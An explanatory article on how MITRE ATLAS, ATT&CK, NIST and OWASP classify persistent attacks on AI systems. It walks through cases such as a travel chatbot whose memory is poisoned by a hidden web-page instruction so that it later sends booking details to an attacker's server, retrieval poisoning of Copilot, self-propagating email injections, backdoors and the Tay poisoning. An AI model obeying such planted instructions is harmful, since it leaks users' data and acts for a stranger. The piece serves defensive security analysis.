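# Persistence as an attack-chain tactic in MITRE ATLAS and similar AI security frameworks

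## Two ways to classify an attack on an AI system

Security frameworks for artificial intelligence are public reference works that name and sort the known ways of attacking AI systems. Three of the best known come from American organisations. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes *ATLAS* (2020) to help security teams describe what an intruder did. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is the taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, for voluntary use by people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that relies largely on volunteers, publishes lists of the most serious risks to guide people who build and secure software. Each framework sorts attacks by something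 different, and the difference is clearest for attacks whose results last.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to read a web page that contains an instruction the user does not see. The assistant saves the instruction to its memory, among ordinary notes about the conversation, and gives a good answer. When the user returns a week later with another request, the assistant loads its notes and acts on the instruction.

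*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives an example. The researchers set up a travel chatbot on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building assistants that can use tools. The chatbot could book and cancel trips and read websites. At the end of each conversation, a language model wrote a summary, which the service stored and inserted into the chatbot's instructions when the same user returned. The researchers hid text in a web page about national parks, and the text ended up in the summary. When the user in their scenario returned several days later to book a trip, the chatbot booked it correctly and, with no visible sign, sent the booking details to an outside server.

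The researchers had not enabled Amazon's optional safeguards. Amazon replied that its filter for such attacks is effective. Unit 42 accepts that the built-in protections stop this particular attack, but says nobody yet has a complete solution to the wider problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence of how often it would succeed against a well-defended product. The adversary doesn't need to own the page. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, from the security company Tenable, reports that text in the comment section of a news site or blog could plant memories in ChatGPT.

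The attack on the travel chatbot could be dated to the day the page was published, the day the chatbot read it or the day the data was stolen. The adversary's achievement could be the theft, or it could be gaining the place in the chatbot's memory that made the theft possible.

### What there is to attack

A language model calculates the text it produces using its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the developer runs the model over data and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Training usually begins with text from a wide range of public sources and continues with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular task. Deployment starts when the developer puts the model into live use. After that, conversations with the model ordinarily don't change the weights, and Unit 42's experiment didn't change them either.

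The context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, does change from one conversation to the next. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and any documents the application has added until the conversation ends. A sentence on a web page and a command from the developer both reach the model as text, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions sharing the same channel.

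Because the context window is short-lived, an assistant can use memory, a store outside the model, to save facts and instructions for later sessions. Microsoft (2026) gives as examples a user's preferred formats, details of past projects and standing rules about citing sources. Developers using Amazon's service can keep such memories for up to 365 days. In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's request and adds them to the model's input. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, often with stored memory. Unit 42's chatbot was an agent, and the booking details leaked through the same tool it used to read websites.

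Most attack names refer to the part of the system that the adversary alters. Training data poisoning means altering the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the adversary wants. For example, an adversary can buy some of the internet domains that host pages on a public list of training data and replace their content. Poisoning may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in an image. Feedback poisoning means corrupting the ratings, corrections or conversations that a deployed system collects and later learns from.

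Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly treats as instructions, and it doesn't change the model's weights. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page. Memory poisoning saves false facts or instructions in the store that an assistant or agent reads in later sessions. Retrieval poisoning, which MITRE calls RAG Poisoning (after retrieval-augmented generation), plants content in the documents that a system searches and adds to the model's input. One attack can fit more than one of these names, because some describe how the attacker gets in and others describe what remains afterward. Unit 42, for example, used indirect prompt injection to poison a system's memory.

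### When the attack happened

A lifecycle stage is the phase of an AI system's life in which an attack happens, chiefly training or deployment. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions: lifecycle stage, type of system, and the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attack on the travel chatbot belongs to the deployment stage despite the delay of several days, because the reading, saving and acting all took place after training had ended.

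Because the attack happened after training, cleaning the chatbot's training data would not have helped, and the repair is mostly a job for whoever runs the application. NIST's glossary defines poisoning attacks as those in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. Memory poisoning, despite its name, is therefore not poisoning in NIST's sense, and indirect prompt injection is the closer category.

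Other attacks involve both training and deployment. An adversary plants a backdoor during training, but it has no effect until the trigger appears in the deployed model's input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. They classify attacks by the stage at which the adversary mounts them, so they put backdoors under training. Feedback poisoning is harder to classify because the adversary interacts only with a deployed system, but the damage to the model occurs in the next round of training.

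### What the adversary achieved

An attack chain is a description of an attack as a series of steps, each with its own goal; "kill chain" is the older name. What the adversary is trying to achieve at a step is a tactic, and a way of achieving it is a technique. Release 2026.07 of ATLAS has 16 tactics. One of them is persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Under ATLAS's definitions the steps of Unit 42's experiment would run roughly like this:

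| Step | Tactic |
|---|---|
| The adversary prepares a web page with a hidden instruction | Resource Development |
| The user passes the link to the chatbot, which fetches the page | Initial Access |
| The model that writes the summary treats the hidden text as an instruction | Execution |
| The service stores the summary, with the instruction in it, in memory | Persistence |
| Days later the chatbot loads the memory and follows the instruction | Execution |
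| The chatbot sends the booking details to the adversary's server | Exfiltration |

Here the delay has its own row. Microsoft made the same choice for a similar attack, in which a link opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Its researchers classified the injected prompt as Execution and the instruction to remember something as Persistence. MITRE does the same when the lasting store is a collection of documents. One ATLAS case study divides an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant into twelve steps. Researchers send an email to a user's inbox, Copilot's retrieval system automatically adds the email to its database, and the hidden instruction takes effect when the user later asks Copilot for something. MITRE classifies adding the email to the database as Persistence and the later effect as Execution.

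Describing an attack as a chain of steps is useful to defenders, since blocking one step may be enough to stop it. Unit 42 argues this about its own experiment, in which a defender could have stopped the attack at the link, the page's content or the summary. Experimenters also divide attacks into steps. The study summarised in Promptfoo's *Hidden in Memory* tested separately whether a false memory gets saved, whether a later session retrieves it and whether it then changes the assistant's behaviour. A single overall success rate would not show which step a defence had blocked.

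A drawback of sorting attacks by goal is that someone has to decide what the goal was. One technique may serve several tactics. MITRE mentions poisoned models in its descriptions of both Persistence and AI Attack Staging, the tactic of preparing an attack on a model, so the same altered model can belong under either tactic, depending on what the adversary wanted from it. MITRE also assigns lifecycle phases to the mitigations in ATLAS, the recommended defences, presumably because defenders need to know when in a project to apply them.

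### What was weak

A list of risks is organized by weakness rather than by timing or goals. The entry that fits the travel chatbot is ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, which OWASP counts among the top risks for agents in 2026, as Schneider notes in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*. The weakness is that text from a stranger's web page could get into a store that the agent later trusted. A developer can use such an entry before any attack, but it is less useful to an investigator working out what happened and in what order.

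An attack's placement is the category or categories to which a framework assigns it. The chatbot's placements under the NIST, MITRE and OWASP schemes do not contradict one another, because they are answers to different questions. The word "persistence" makes it easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

### Lasting access and lasting effect

An adversary has lasting access when they can come back to a system and act again. For example, an intruder breaks into a company's server with a stolen password and creates a hidden account. After the company restarts the server and changes the password, the intruder still logs in through the hidden account, copying files one day and installing software the next.

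An attack has lasting effect when a change the adversary planted keeps working without further action from them. Suppose a model inspects parts on a production line, and an adversary slips doctored examples into its training data so that the finished model passes one kind of cracked part as sound. NIST calls this targeted poisoning, an attack that changes a model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples. The adversary cannot log in to anything or give the model new orders, but the model keeps passing the cracked parts until somebody notices and retrains it.

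The remedies have little in common. Deleting the hidden account stops the intruder from getting back in through it, though other routes may remain. The factory has no intruder to shut out, so changing every password there would not fix the model.

MITRE's general definition of persistence is keeping access, but its entries for particular techniques can describe a lasting effect instead. *Memory* covers adversaries who "persist changes to the LLM [large language model] to future chat sessions", and the broader entry above it, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers lasting changes in an agent's behaviour. Whether the adversary also keeps access depends on what they plant.

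In the cases that Microsoft collected, the attacker probably had no ongoing access to the assistant. Over 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, with instructions for assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. Many were behind buttons marked "Summarize with AI". Microsoft counted attempts, and whether they worked varied by assistant. Where one did work, the assistant would favour the company in later conversations, but the company could not make it do anything else. *ASI06*, an online guide to OWASP's entry, says the attacker "does not need ongoing access". Cutting off the source would not undo the change. In ChatGPT, false memories stay until the user removes them by hand, according to *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red.

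Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* demonstrates access in the full sense. A ChatGPT instance kept taking new instructions from an outside server, so whoever ran the server could change them during the conversation without needing a hidden account.

Unit 42's travel chatbot example falls somewhere between the two. The planted instruction was fixed and worked without further effort from the adversary, which makes it an effect. But the adversary's server received the user's new booking details, and an intruder with a hidden account might have wanted little more than that.

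## From the kill chain to the first ATLAS, 2011 to 2024

Descriptions of attacks on ordinary computer networks included persistence as a step years before anyone applied the word to AI. Attackers who broke into these networks often wanted to be able to get back in after a machine was restarted or a password was changed. MITRE's definition comes from that setting, so it fits a hidden account better than a model trained on poisoned data.

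### The intrusion kill chain

In the 2000s, some groups spent years breaking into government and company networks to steal military and commercial secrets. Defenders relied mostly on antivirus programs and on fixing known software flaws, which worked against self-spreading viruses but less well against people who changed their methods after each failure. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) proposed that defenders study each intrusion as a series of steps and look for places to stop the next intrusion.

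All three worked for Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from the armed forces, where it means the process of finding a target, attacking it and assessing the result. A failure at any point interrupts the process. In their version the intruder has seven steps to complete:

| Step | What the intruder does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Picks a target and gathers information, such as staff email addresses |
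| Weaponization | Packs a remote-access program together with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), often inside an ordinary-looking document |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target, most often by email attachment, website or USB stick |
| Exploitation | Sets off the code, through a software flaw or by tricking a user |
| Installation | Puts the remote-access program or a backdoor on the victim's machine |
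| Command and control | Makes the machine contact an outside server, which opens a channel for giving it orders |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines |

The installation step corresponds to what later frameworks call persistence. Hutchins and colleagues define it as the step that lets the adversary "maintain persistence inside the environment". An exploit may run the intruder's code only once. If nothing stays on the machine, a restart can end the intrusion, and the intruder has to start again with another email.

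The intruders whom Lockheed Martin tracked stayed on a machine as a means to theft, which came last. They worked largely by hand, so they needed the outside channel before they could do much. Persistence in this scheme is therefore lasting access, meaning that a person outside the network can return to a machine inside it and decide what to do next.

Two words from the paper have since changed or gained meanings. In 2011, a backdoor was a program or setting that let an intruder back into a machine, where they could do whatever the machine allowed. The word now also refers to hidden behaviour in an AI model, and anyone who knows the trigger gets only that behaviour. "Persistent" also described the intruders, as in "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's name for a skilled group that keeps trying, whether or not it achieves persistence on any machine.

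The paper claims that blocking any one step stops the attack. For each step, it lists tools that could detect, deny or disrupt it. Against installation, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect a new program, confining the program to one part of the file system can keep it from establishing itself, and antivirus software can interrupt it.

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a group that attacks three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a previously unknown exploit in the package. In March the group reuses the exploit but changes the packaging and delivery, which gets it past the defences at those two steps, though another defence still works. By June the defenders have protection at most steps. Because the intruder has to reuse some tools to keep costs down, what the defenders learn from one attempt helps against the next.

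Because the stages of the kill chain come in a fixed order, an analyst who finds an installed program knows that delivery and exploitation have already succeeded, and can work backwards to find out how. The order also limits which attacks the chain describes well, since it assumes that somebody has broken into a machine before anything stays there.

### ATT&CK's tactics and techniques

MITRE started from a similar problem but built something more detailed. In 2010 it set up a research environment called FMX inside its corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. The exercises assumed that the intruder was already inside. To compare results, the teams needed a common list of what real intruders do after getting in. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how that list became a public reference work. MITRE made the first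 version for Windows networks in September 2013 and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

In ATT&CK, a tactic is an intruder's goal, such as Credential Access, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as copying passwords out of the operating system's memory. *Just what are “tactics”?*, a post from the TaoSecurity blog, objects to calling goals tactics, though its author describes this as a minor point.

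Unlike the kill chain's steps, ATT&CK's tactics have no required order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an adversary's goals change during an operation and that a single intrusion may not include every tactic. An intruder who copies a database and leaves within an hour may never establish persistence, while one who moves between machines may establish it on one and then again on the next.

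MITRE treats tactics as tags, so one technique can carry several. The adversary's goal determines the tag, so the same act can fall under different tactics. Strom and colleagues give the example of deleting files. An intruder who does this to cover their tracks is using the tactic of evading defences, while one who does it to hurt the owner is using Impact, the tactic of damaging or disrupting a system.

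Strom and colleagues also discuss SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a badly protected web form and the database runs them. The commands could make a server download more code, which could give the intruder persistence. MITRE nevertheless classifies SQL injection as a way of exploiting a public-facing application, under Initial Access rather than Persistence, because intruders were known to use it to get in.

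The set of tactics can change too. The first version of ATT&CK had no separate tactic for collecting data, because MITRE saw collecting and removing it as one action. MITRE split them after deciding that they happen at different times and that defenders can detect them in different places. It added Impact in 2019, when extortion and destructive attacks had become too common to leave out. Both changes followed from what intruders were doing. MITRE also accepts techniques mainly on evidence of real use, with some room for published research that intruders are likely to copy.

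### Scheduled Task/Job

The major operating systems can all run a program at a set time, which administrators use for routine jobs such as backups. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) describes several reasons intruders use this feature too. An intruder can schedule a program to start whenever the machine starts, or once a week, so that it runs again after a restart. The task can run under an account with more rights than the intruder has. An intruder can also use a task to run a program once and make it look like the work of a trusted part of the system.

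A copy of the entry kept by the security company Y-Security lists three tags for this technique: Execution, Persistence and Privilege Escalation (gaining higher-level permissions).

Scheduled tasks need more than one tactic tag because attackers use them for different purposes. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), a narrower entry on the Windows version of the feature, includes examples of both Execution and Persistence. During the 2022 attack on Ukraine's power supply, a group known as Sandworm Team used scheduled tasks to start CaddyWiper, a program that erases data, at a chosen time. This served Execution, since the program did not need to run again after erasing the machine. The malicious program Agent Tesla has used scheduled tasks for Persistence. An administrator looking at the list of tasks might see little difference between the two uses.

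The overlap with Privilege Escalation has a different cause. MITRE notes that the operating-system features that let an intruder persist can often run programs with raised permissions, so a single scheduled task may achieve both goals at once. Strom and colleagues mention that only some ways of scheduling a task can raise an intruder's permissions, so MITRE lets a sub-technique carry fewer tags than its parent technique.

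### What ATT&CK means by persistence

Persistence is tactic TA0003 in ATT&CK. MITRE defines it as the techniques adversaries use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". These techniques include any access, action or configuration change that lets adversaries keep their foothold.

Persistence techniques differ more than the definition suggests. Creating an account or adding a login key lets a person get back in. Other techniques keep a program running. An intruder can set it to start at login, register it as a background service, or disguise it as a screensaver, which runs when the user is away. MITRE describes some of these techniques as ways to execute malicious code repeatedly.

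In a 2025 attack in Poland, according to MITRE, the attackers set scheduled tasks on FortiGate devices, which protect the edge of a network, to run their scripts every week. This is persistence through a running program, since the scripts work whether or not anybody logs in. ATT&CK's persistence tactic therefore already included something close to a lasting effect, and reading it strictly as access for a person would exclude techniques that MITRE has listed for years.

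Even so, whoever set those weekly tasks had got into the devices first. ATT&CK covers intrusions into computer networks, so it was reasonable to assume an earlier break-in. Anyone adapting it to attacks on machine learning had less reason to assume this.

### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine-learning systems in the style of ATT&CK. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) names IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch among the 11 contributing organisations. Microsoft reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over the previous four years. It also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI would use poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed to fool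 a model. The forecast shows what the industry expected but is weak evidence of how much poisoning was happening.

The matrix was for security analysts, and its makers chose ATT&CK as the template because analysts already knew it. MITRE's page for the project lists Blake Strom, who was first author on ATT&CK's design paper, among Microsoft's contributors.

The new table kept ATT&CK's structure, with tactics as column headings and techniques as the entries below them. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) also explains how the two differ. ATT&CK for company networks covers components such as workstations, databases and network equipment, and its tactic names are shorthand, so "Persistence" means persistence in a corporate network. A machine-learning system is usually part of such a network, but the matrix was designed to highlight what is distinctive about the machine-learning system.

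An adversary who attacks an AI system can persist in the model or its training data as well as in the network. ATT&CK already covered persistence in the network, such as an intruder creating an account on the server that runs a model. If an adversary changes the model's weights, the change remains when the owner copies the model to another server. If they change the training data, the effects can reappear in every model the owner later trains on it. All of these changes survive a restart, and the changes to weights and data also survive a password change.

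The evidence for the first entries was thinner than in ATT&CK. MITRE described them as vulnerabilities and behaviours that it and Microsoft had checked against machine-learning systems in live use. That standard is reasonable but differs from ATT&CK's preference for what intruders have been caught doing, because an attack can work on a live system without anyone having used it in a real attack. The case studies included incidents and outside research, but also an exercise by Microsoft's own red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) and a case from a team at Bosch.

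Strom and colleagues had foreseen this sort of borrowing from ATT&CK. They name two situations in which someone can follow their method without producing an ATT&CK model. One is a field with little or no information about real adversaries, where much of the content would have to come from theory or red teams. The other is a subject outside computer networks, such as disinformation campaigns, for which a project called AMITT had already adapted the method. They considered both uses valid. A 2020 catalogue of attacks on machine learning came close to the first situation, since its subject was still computer systems but the record of real attacks was short.

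### ATLAS and its definition of persistence

According to a glossary by Law of the University of South Australia, more organisations joined in 2021 and the matrix became ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE announced ATLAS in a notice on its *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* page as a new, interactive release of the matrix with more case studies.

ATLAS draws on ATT&CK, and 14 of its 16 current tactics link to an ATT&CK counterpart, including Persistence, which links to TA0003. AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no such link. AI Model Access covers ways of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to ordinary use of a product that contains it.

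MITRE's ATLAS entry for Persistence, AML.TA0006, dates from January 2022. It repeats almost exactly ATT&CK's wording about keeping access across restarts and changed credentials. In place of ATT&CK's mention of hijacked code and startup programs, it says that adversaries commonly leave behind "modified ML artifacts such as poisoned training data or manipulated AI models". MITRE edited the entry in April 2025 but left "ML" in that sentence, although the line above it now refers to AI artifacts. MITRE has since added many techniques under this tactic, mostly for agents.

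The added sentence is hard to reconcile with the wording before it. An attacker could buy an expired web domain that a public dataset still lists and replace the pictures there with doctored ones. A company the attacker has never heard of, and may never learn exists, could then download the dataset and train a model on it. The attacker has never been inside the company's network or used any of its accounts, so it is hard to see what access the altered data helps them keep.

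One reply is that the altered model is itself the foothold. Suppose the company's model recognises faces at the office door, and the doctored pictures trained it to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a member of staff. The adversary can then enter repeatedly. This access survives the interruptions named in the definition, because restarting the system or giving every employee a new pass doesn't change the model.

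This is a good reply, though it works best for a model with a trigger that the adversary can present to it. The first time the adversary walks through the door, however, the glasses gain them access, which looks like Initial Access by ATLAS's definitions. ATT&CK's rules allow one technique to serve several tactics, so an analyst can tag the poisoning as both Initial Access and Persistence, since it both provides access and maintains it. But the analyst can't find an earlier foothold that the poisoning preserved, as they could with the tasks on the Polish devices.

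The reply is less convincing for a poisoned model without such a use, like the one on the production line that passes cracked parts. That model gives the adversary no way in. It is a foothold only in the sense that the adversary has influence over the company, which is a looser idea than the one in ATT&CK.

The security company HiddenLayer takes roughly that looser view. It describes persistence as surviving a restart and counts poisoned data on a disk and backdoored model files as examples. Nearly every poisoned model qualifies under that definition, whether it lets the adversary return or only keeps making mistakes.

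In the kill chain, installation leads directly to command and control, because an intruder with a foothold wants to send commands. MITRE dates its ATLAS entry for Persistence to January 2022 and its entry for Command and Control to April 2024. Between those dates, ATLAS had a category for staying in a system but none for directing it from outside. That gap would be odd in a catalogue of network intrusions, but it makes more sense for attacks in which the adversary plants a change and leaves.

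Part of the difficulty is that poisoning could belong under other tactics as well. Besides AI Attack Staging, two further tactics have definitions broad enough to admit it:

| ATLAS tactic | What the tactic covers | When poisoning would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | Creating, buying or stealing things that support an attack, including AI artifacts | The adversary prepares a doctored dataset for somebody to download |
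| AI Attack Staging | Preparing an attack on the target model | The adversary plants a backdoor to use at a later step |
| Persistence | Keeping a foothold through interruptions | The adversary wants to be able to return through the altered model |
| Impact | Disrupting systems or compromising their integrity | The wrong output is what the adversary was after |

The cracked parts fit best in the last row, Impact, which MITRE defines to include business processes that look fine but have been altered to suit the adversary. If ATT&CK's rule about deleted files applies, the analyst should ask what the adversary wanted. An adversary who wanted faulty parts to reach customers has already succeeded. The model's long use makes the damage worse but doesn't change the adversary's purpose.

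Analysts often don't know an adversary's purpose. A doctored dataset on a public website looks the same whether the person who altered it wants to enter a building, ruin a competitor's product or publish a paper on how easy it was. Network intruders usually leave more evidence of their purpose because they keep acting after they get in. A data poisoner may act once, long before anybody notices, so the analyst is likely to choose a tactic based on what the model does rather than on what the adversary did next.

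### Tay

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the clearest early case of an attack on a system that was learning partly from its users. Groups of users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. MITRE included "Tay Poisoning" in the seven case studies for the 2020 matrix, and it was the only one named after poisoning. It is now ATLAS case study AML.CS0009.

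The attack has four steps under ATLAS's definitions. First, users talked to Tay on Twitter. This was AI Model Access, which includes reaching a model through a product built on it. Microsoft had invited the public to talk to Tay, so no one had to break in. Next, the users' messages entered the material from which Tay learned. This fits Initial Access, when an adversary gets a first foothold in a system. Anyone who thought of Tay's conversations only as output would have left this step unguarded.

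The third step was Persistence. Users repeatedly sent Tay similar messages, which shifted what it had learned. ATLAS's definition of Persistence gives poisoned training data as an example of what adversaries leave behind. The last step was Impact, when Tay sent offensive messages to people who had taken no part in the attack. ATLAS's definition of Impact includes eroding confidence in a system, and in this case Microsoft itself lost confidence in Tay.

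Some of Tay's worst messages came from users who had told it to repeat their words, and repeating a sentence doesn't affect later conversations. Only behaviour that Tay learned could have lasted and so counted as Persistence. The public record doesn't show how much of its behaviour was learned.

The users also did not have to work to keep their access, because Twitter let them write to Tay for as long as Microsoft left it running, whether or not it learned from them. Their messages changed how Tay spoke to others. The change lasted less than a day because it was so conspicuous that Microsoft shut Tay down. A subtler change, such as a slight preference for one company's products, might have lasted much longer.

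Tay also shows a weakness in the argument that an altered model is a foothold. The users already had the only kind of access they wanted, and altering the model added nothing to it. But the third step does differ from the steps before and after it, because without it the users' rudeness would not have affected Tay's conversations with other people. If ATLAS's analysts want a name for that effect, Persistence is the closest term in ATT&CK.

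## Classification by lifecycle stage, from 2006 to NIST's 2025 taxonomy

Ten years before Tay, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) described attacks on systems that keep learning while in use. Its example was a program that learns to tell network intrusions from normal traffic. The paper called an attack causative if it alters training by influencing the training data, and exploratory if it leaves training alone and, for instance, probes the trained program for intrusions it misses. It also classified attacks by how narrow their target was, and by whether they let intrusions through or caused so many errors that the program became useless. The split between causative and exploratory attacks is an ancestor of NIST's lifecycle stages, but it is based on what an attack changes, not on when the adversary acts. The paper noted that a program that never stops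 training gives an adversary a continuing chance to shape it, and that gradual attacks of this kind may be hard to detect.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST's series of taxonomies begins with a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues. Four of its five authors worked for MITRE, which released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with Microsoft a year later, so MITRE's staff contributed to both ways of classifying attacks. NIST's (2019) summary of the draft placed the new security problems of machine learning in two phases, training and testing, where testing meant inference, or running a trained model on new inputs. *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, by Galyardt, VanHoudnos and a colleague, described the draft as focused on classification and on models that learn from labelled examples, and urged NIST to take a broader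 view.

The text was still a draft in March 2023, when NIST replaced it with a new draft by Oprea and Vassilev, the earliest version of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST took comments until the end of September and published the finished edition on 4 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on adversarial machine learning threats*. Fordyce and Anderson had joined as authors by then, and the finished edition's keywords include "large language model" and "chatbot".

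The next edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, came out on 24 March 2025. NIST had updated and restructured the section on generative AI, according to Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems*. The two new authors, Hamin and Davies, came from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. In June 2025 NIST announced an error on the first page of the edition's index of attacks, which a later revision may correct. In May 2026 the OECD's public list of AI policies gained an entry for the edition.

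### How NIST classifies an attack

The 2025 edition has separate taxonomies for predictive AI, which assigns a label or a number to an input (as a spam filter does), and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each, Vassilev and colleagues apply their other four dimensions: stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

"Goal" has a narrower meaning here than in ATLAS and refers to the property of the system that the adversary damages. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its task and produce what the adversary wants. A privacy compromise exposes restricted information, such as training data or a user's documents. Generative AI has an additional category, misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce.

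This narrower meaning avoids one of the difficulties with ATLAS's tactics, because an analyst can classify an attack without knowing why the attacker did it. For example, doctoring training pictures is an integrity violation whether the person does it to get into a building or to publish a paper.

Capabilities are what the adversary can change or access. For predictive AI, they include control over training data, the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code or the inputs during use. An adversary with none of these may still have query access, the ability to send the model inputs and see the results. For generative AI, NIST adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the system will read while running. The adversary's knowledge of the system ranges from complete in white-box attacks to little or none in black-box attacks.

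Stage and goal together narrow an attack down to a few classes:

| Goal | Attacks during training | Attacks during deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Poisoning that makes the whole model worse | Inputs that use up time and energy; injected prompts that set the model long, useless tasks |
| Integrity violation | Targeted poisoning; backdoor poisoning | Evasion (altering an input so that a trained model misreads it); indirect prompt injection |
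| Privacy compromise | Backdoor poisoning, for generative AI | Extracting training data; injected prompts that leak a user's data |
| Misuse enablement | A backdoor that switches off the model's restrictions | Jailbreaks (prompts that a user writes to get past the restrictions) |

Suppose an adversary wants a car's camera system to misread a stop sign. They could put specially designed stickers on the sign, which is evasion, or slip doctored pictures of signs into the training data, which is poisoning. Both are integrity violations and may make the car behave the same way, but the maker has to respond to them differently because only poisoning changes the model.

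An attack's class also depends on the attacker's goal. In one early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam messages with words common in legitimate email and got the messages into the training data. The filter then began to reject legitimate email. NIST calls this availability poisoning, since the aim was to make the whole filter useless. If the doctored messages had affected only a few chosen emails, the attack would have been targeted poisoning.

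NIST lists a class under several goals when the same method serves all of them, much as MITRE lists a technique under several tactics. The index doesn't always match the text. For example, it lists only prompt injection under misuse enablement, but section 3.2.1 describes a backdoor phrase that works as a jailbreak for any request.

### Where NIST places attacks that last

There is no category for persistence in the 2025 edition. Vassilev and colleagues use the verb "persist" in its ordinary sense, for example when they say that a backdoor can persist through later training. To find attacks with lasting results, a reader has to look in several chapters:

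| Attack | Sections | NIST's class | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | 2.3.1 to 2.3.3, 3.2.1 | Data poisoning | Training |
| Changing the model directly | 2.3.4, 3.2.2 | Model poisoning | Training |
| Planting a backdoor | 2.3.3, 3.2.1, 3.2.2 | Backdoor poisoning | Training |
| Supplying a tampered model | 2.3.4, 3.2.2 | Supply chain attack | Training |
| Poisoning human feedback used in training | 3.2.1 | Data poisoning | Training |
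| Poisoning a released system that keeps learning | 2.3.5 | Poisoning | Training |
| Retrieval poisoning | 3.4.2 | Indirect prompt injection | Deployment |
| Self-propagating injection | 3.4.2 | Indirect prompt injection | Deployment |
| Memory poisoning | None (3.5 mentions memory) | None | None |

Most research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model and send their changes to a server, which combines them. A compromised device can send malicious changes. Most backdoors planted this way fade if the compromised devices stop taking part regularly, though adversaries can make them last longer by putting them in parameters that the model rarely uses. An adversary may therefore need continued access to the training process to renew a backdoor before it fades.

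Supply chain attacks fit awkwardly into the scheme. The index lists them beside availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, although a supply chain is a route into the system and the others are kinds of damage. Section 3.2 treats both data poisoning and model poisoning as supply chain attacks on generative AI, but the index includes only model poisoning under that heading, so a company that downloads a poisoned dataset has suffered a supply chain attack only according to the chapter.

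NIST discusses human feedback only briefly. Developers often train a language model towards the answers people prefer when comparing several. Section 3.2.1 notes that poisoning can affect this step, since developers may deliberately collect the data from a large number of people. The section does not separately discuss ratings from a product's ordinary users after release.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists retrieval poisoning as "knowledge base poisoning", a technique within indirect prompt injection. Like memory poisoning, it isn't poisoning in NIST's sense, because it doesn't affect the model's training. The attacker capability it uses is resource control. The planted document may stay in the collection for months, but NIST puts it in the same class as a web page the system reads once.

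A self-propagating injection spreads from one system to others. For example, an adversary's email might instruct the recipient's assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the address book. Clearing one mailbox would not end the attack, because copies in other people's mailboxes could come back. In ordinary network security this would be a worm, as Vassilev and colleagues also note. They classify it as an integrity attack, so the classification does not reflect its ability to survive a local repair.

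NIST mentions memory once, in section 3.5, as a feature that agents may have, and assigns no class to attacks on it. In the same section, NIST says that agents can be vulnerable to many of the attacks listed for generative AI, including indirect prompt injection, and that research on agent security was still at an early stage. That was a fair description of the research in March 2025, seven months before Unit 42 published its travel chatbot experiment.

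### What a defender can learn from the stage

Knowing the stage of an attack helps a defender work out who controlled the system when the attack got in. Vassilev and colleagues point out that, for generative AI, different companies may collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. A travel company that rents a language model can decide which web pages its chatbot reads, but it usually can't examine the data another company used to train the model.

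Each stage also allows different checks. The publisher of a dataset of web links to pictures can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, for each picture. A developer who downloads the picture later can recompute the hash, and a mismatch would reveal a replaced picture. The check doesn't help if the picture was already doctored when the publisher made the dataset.

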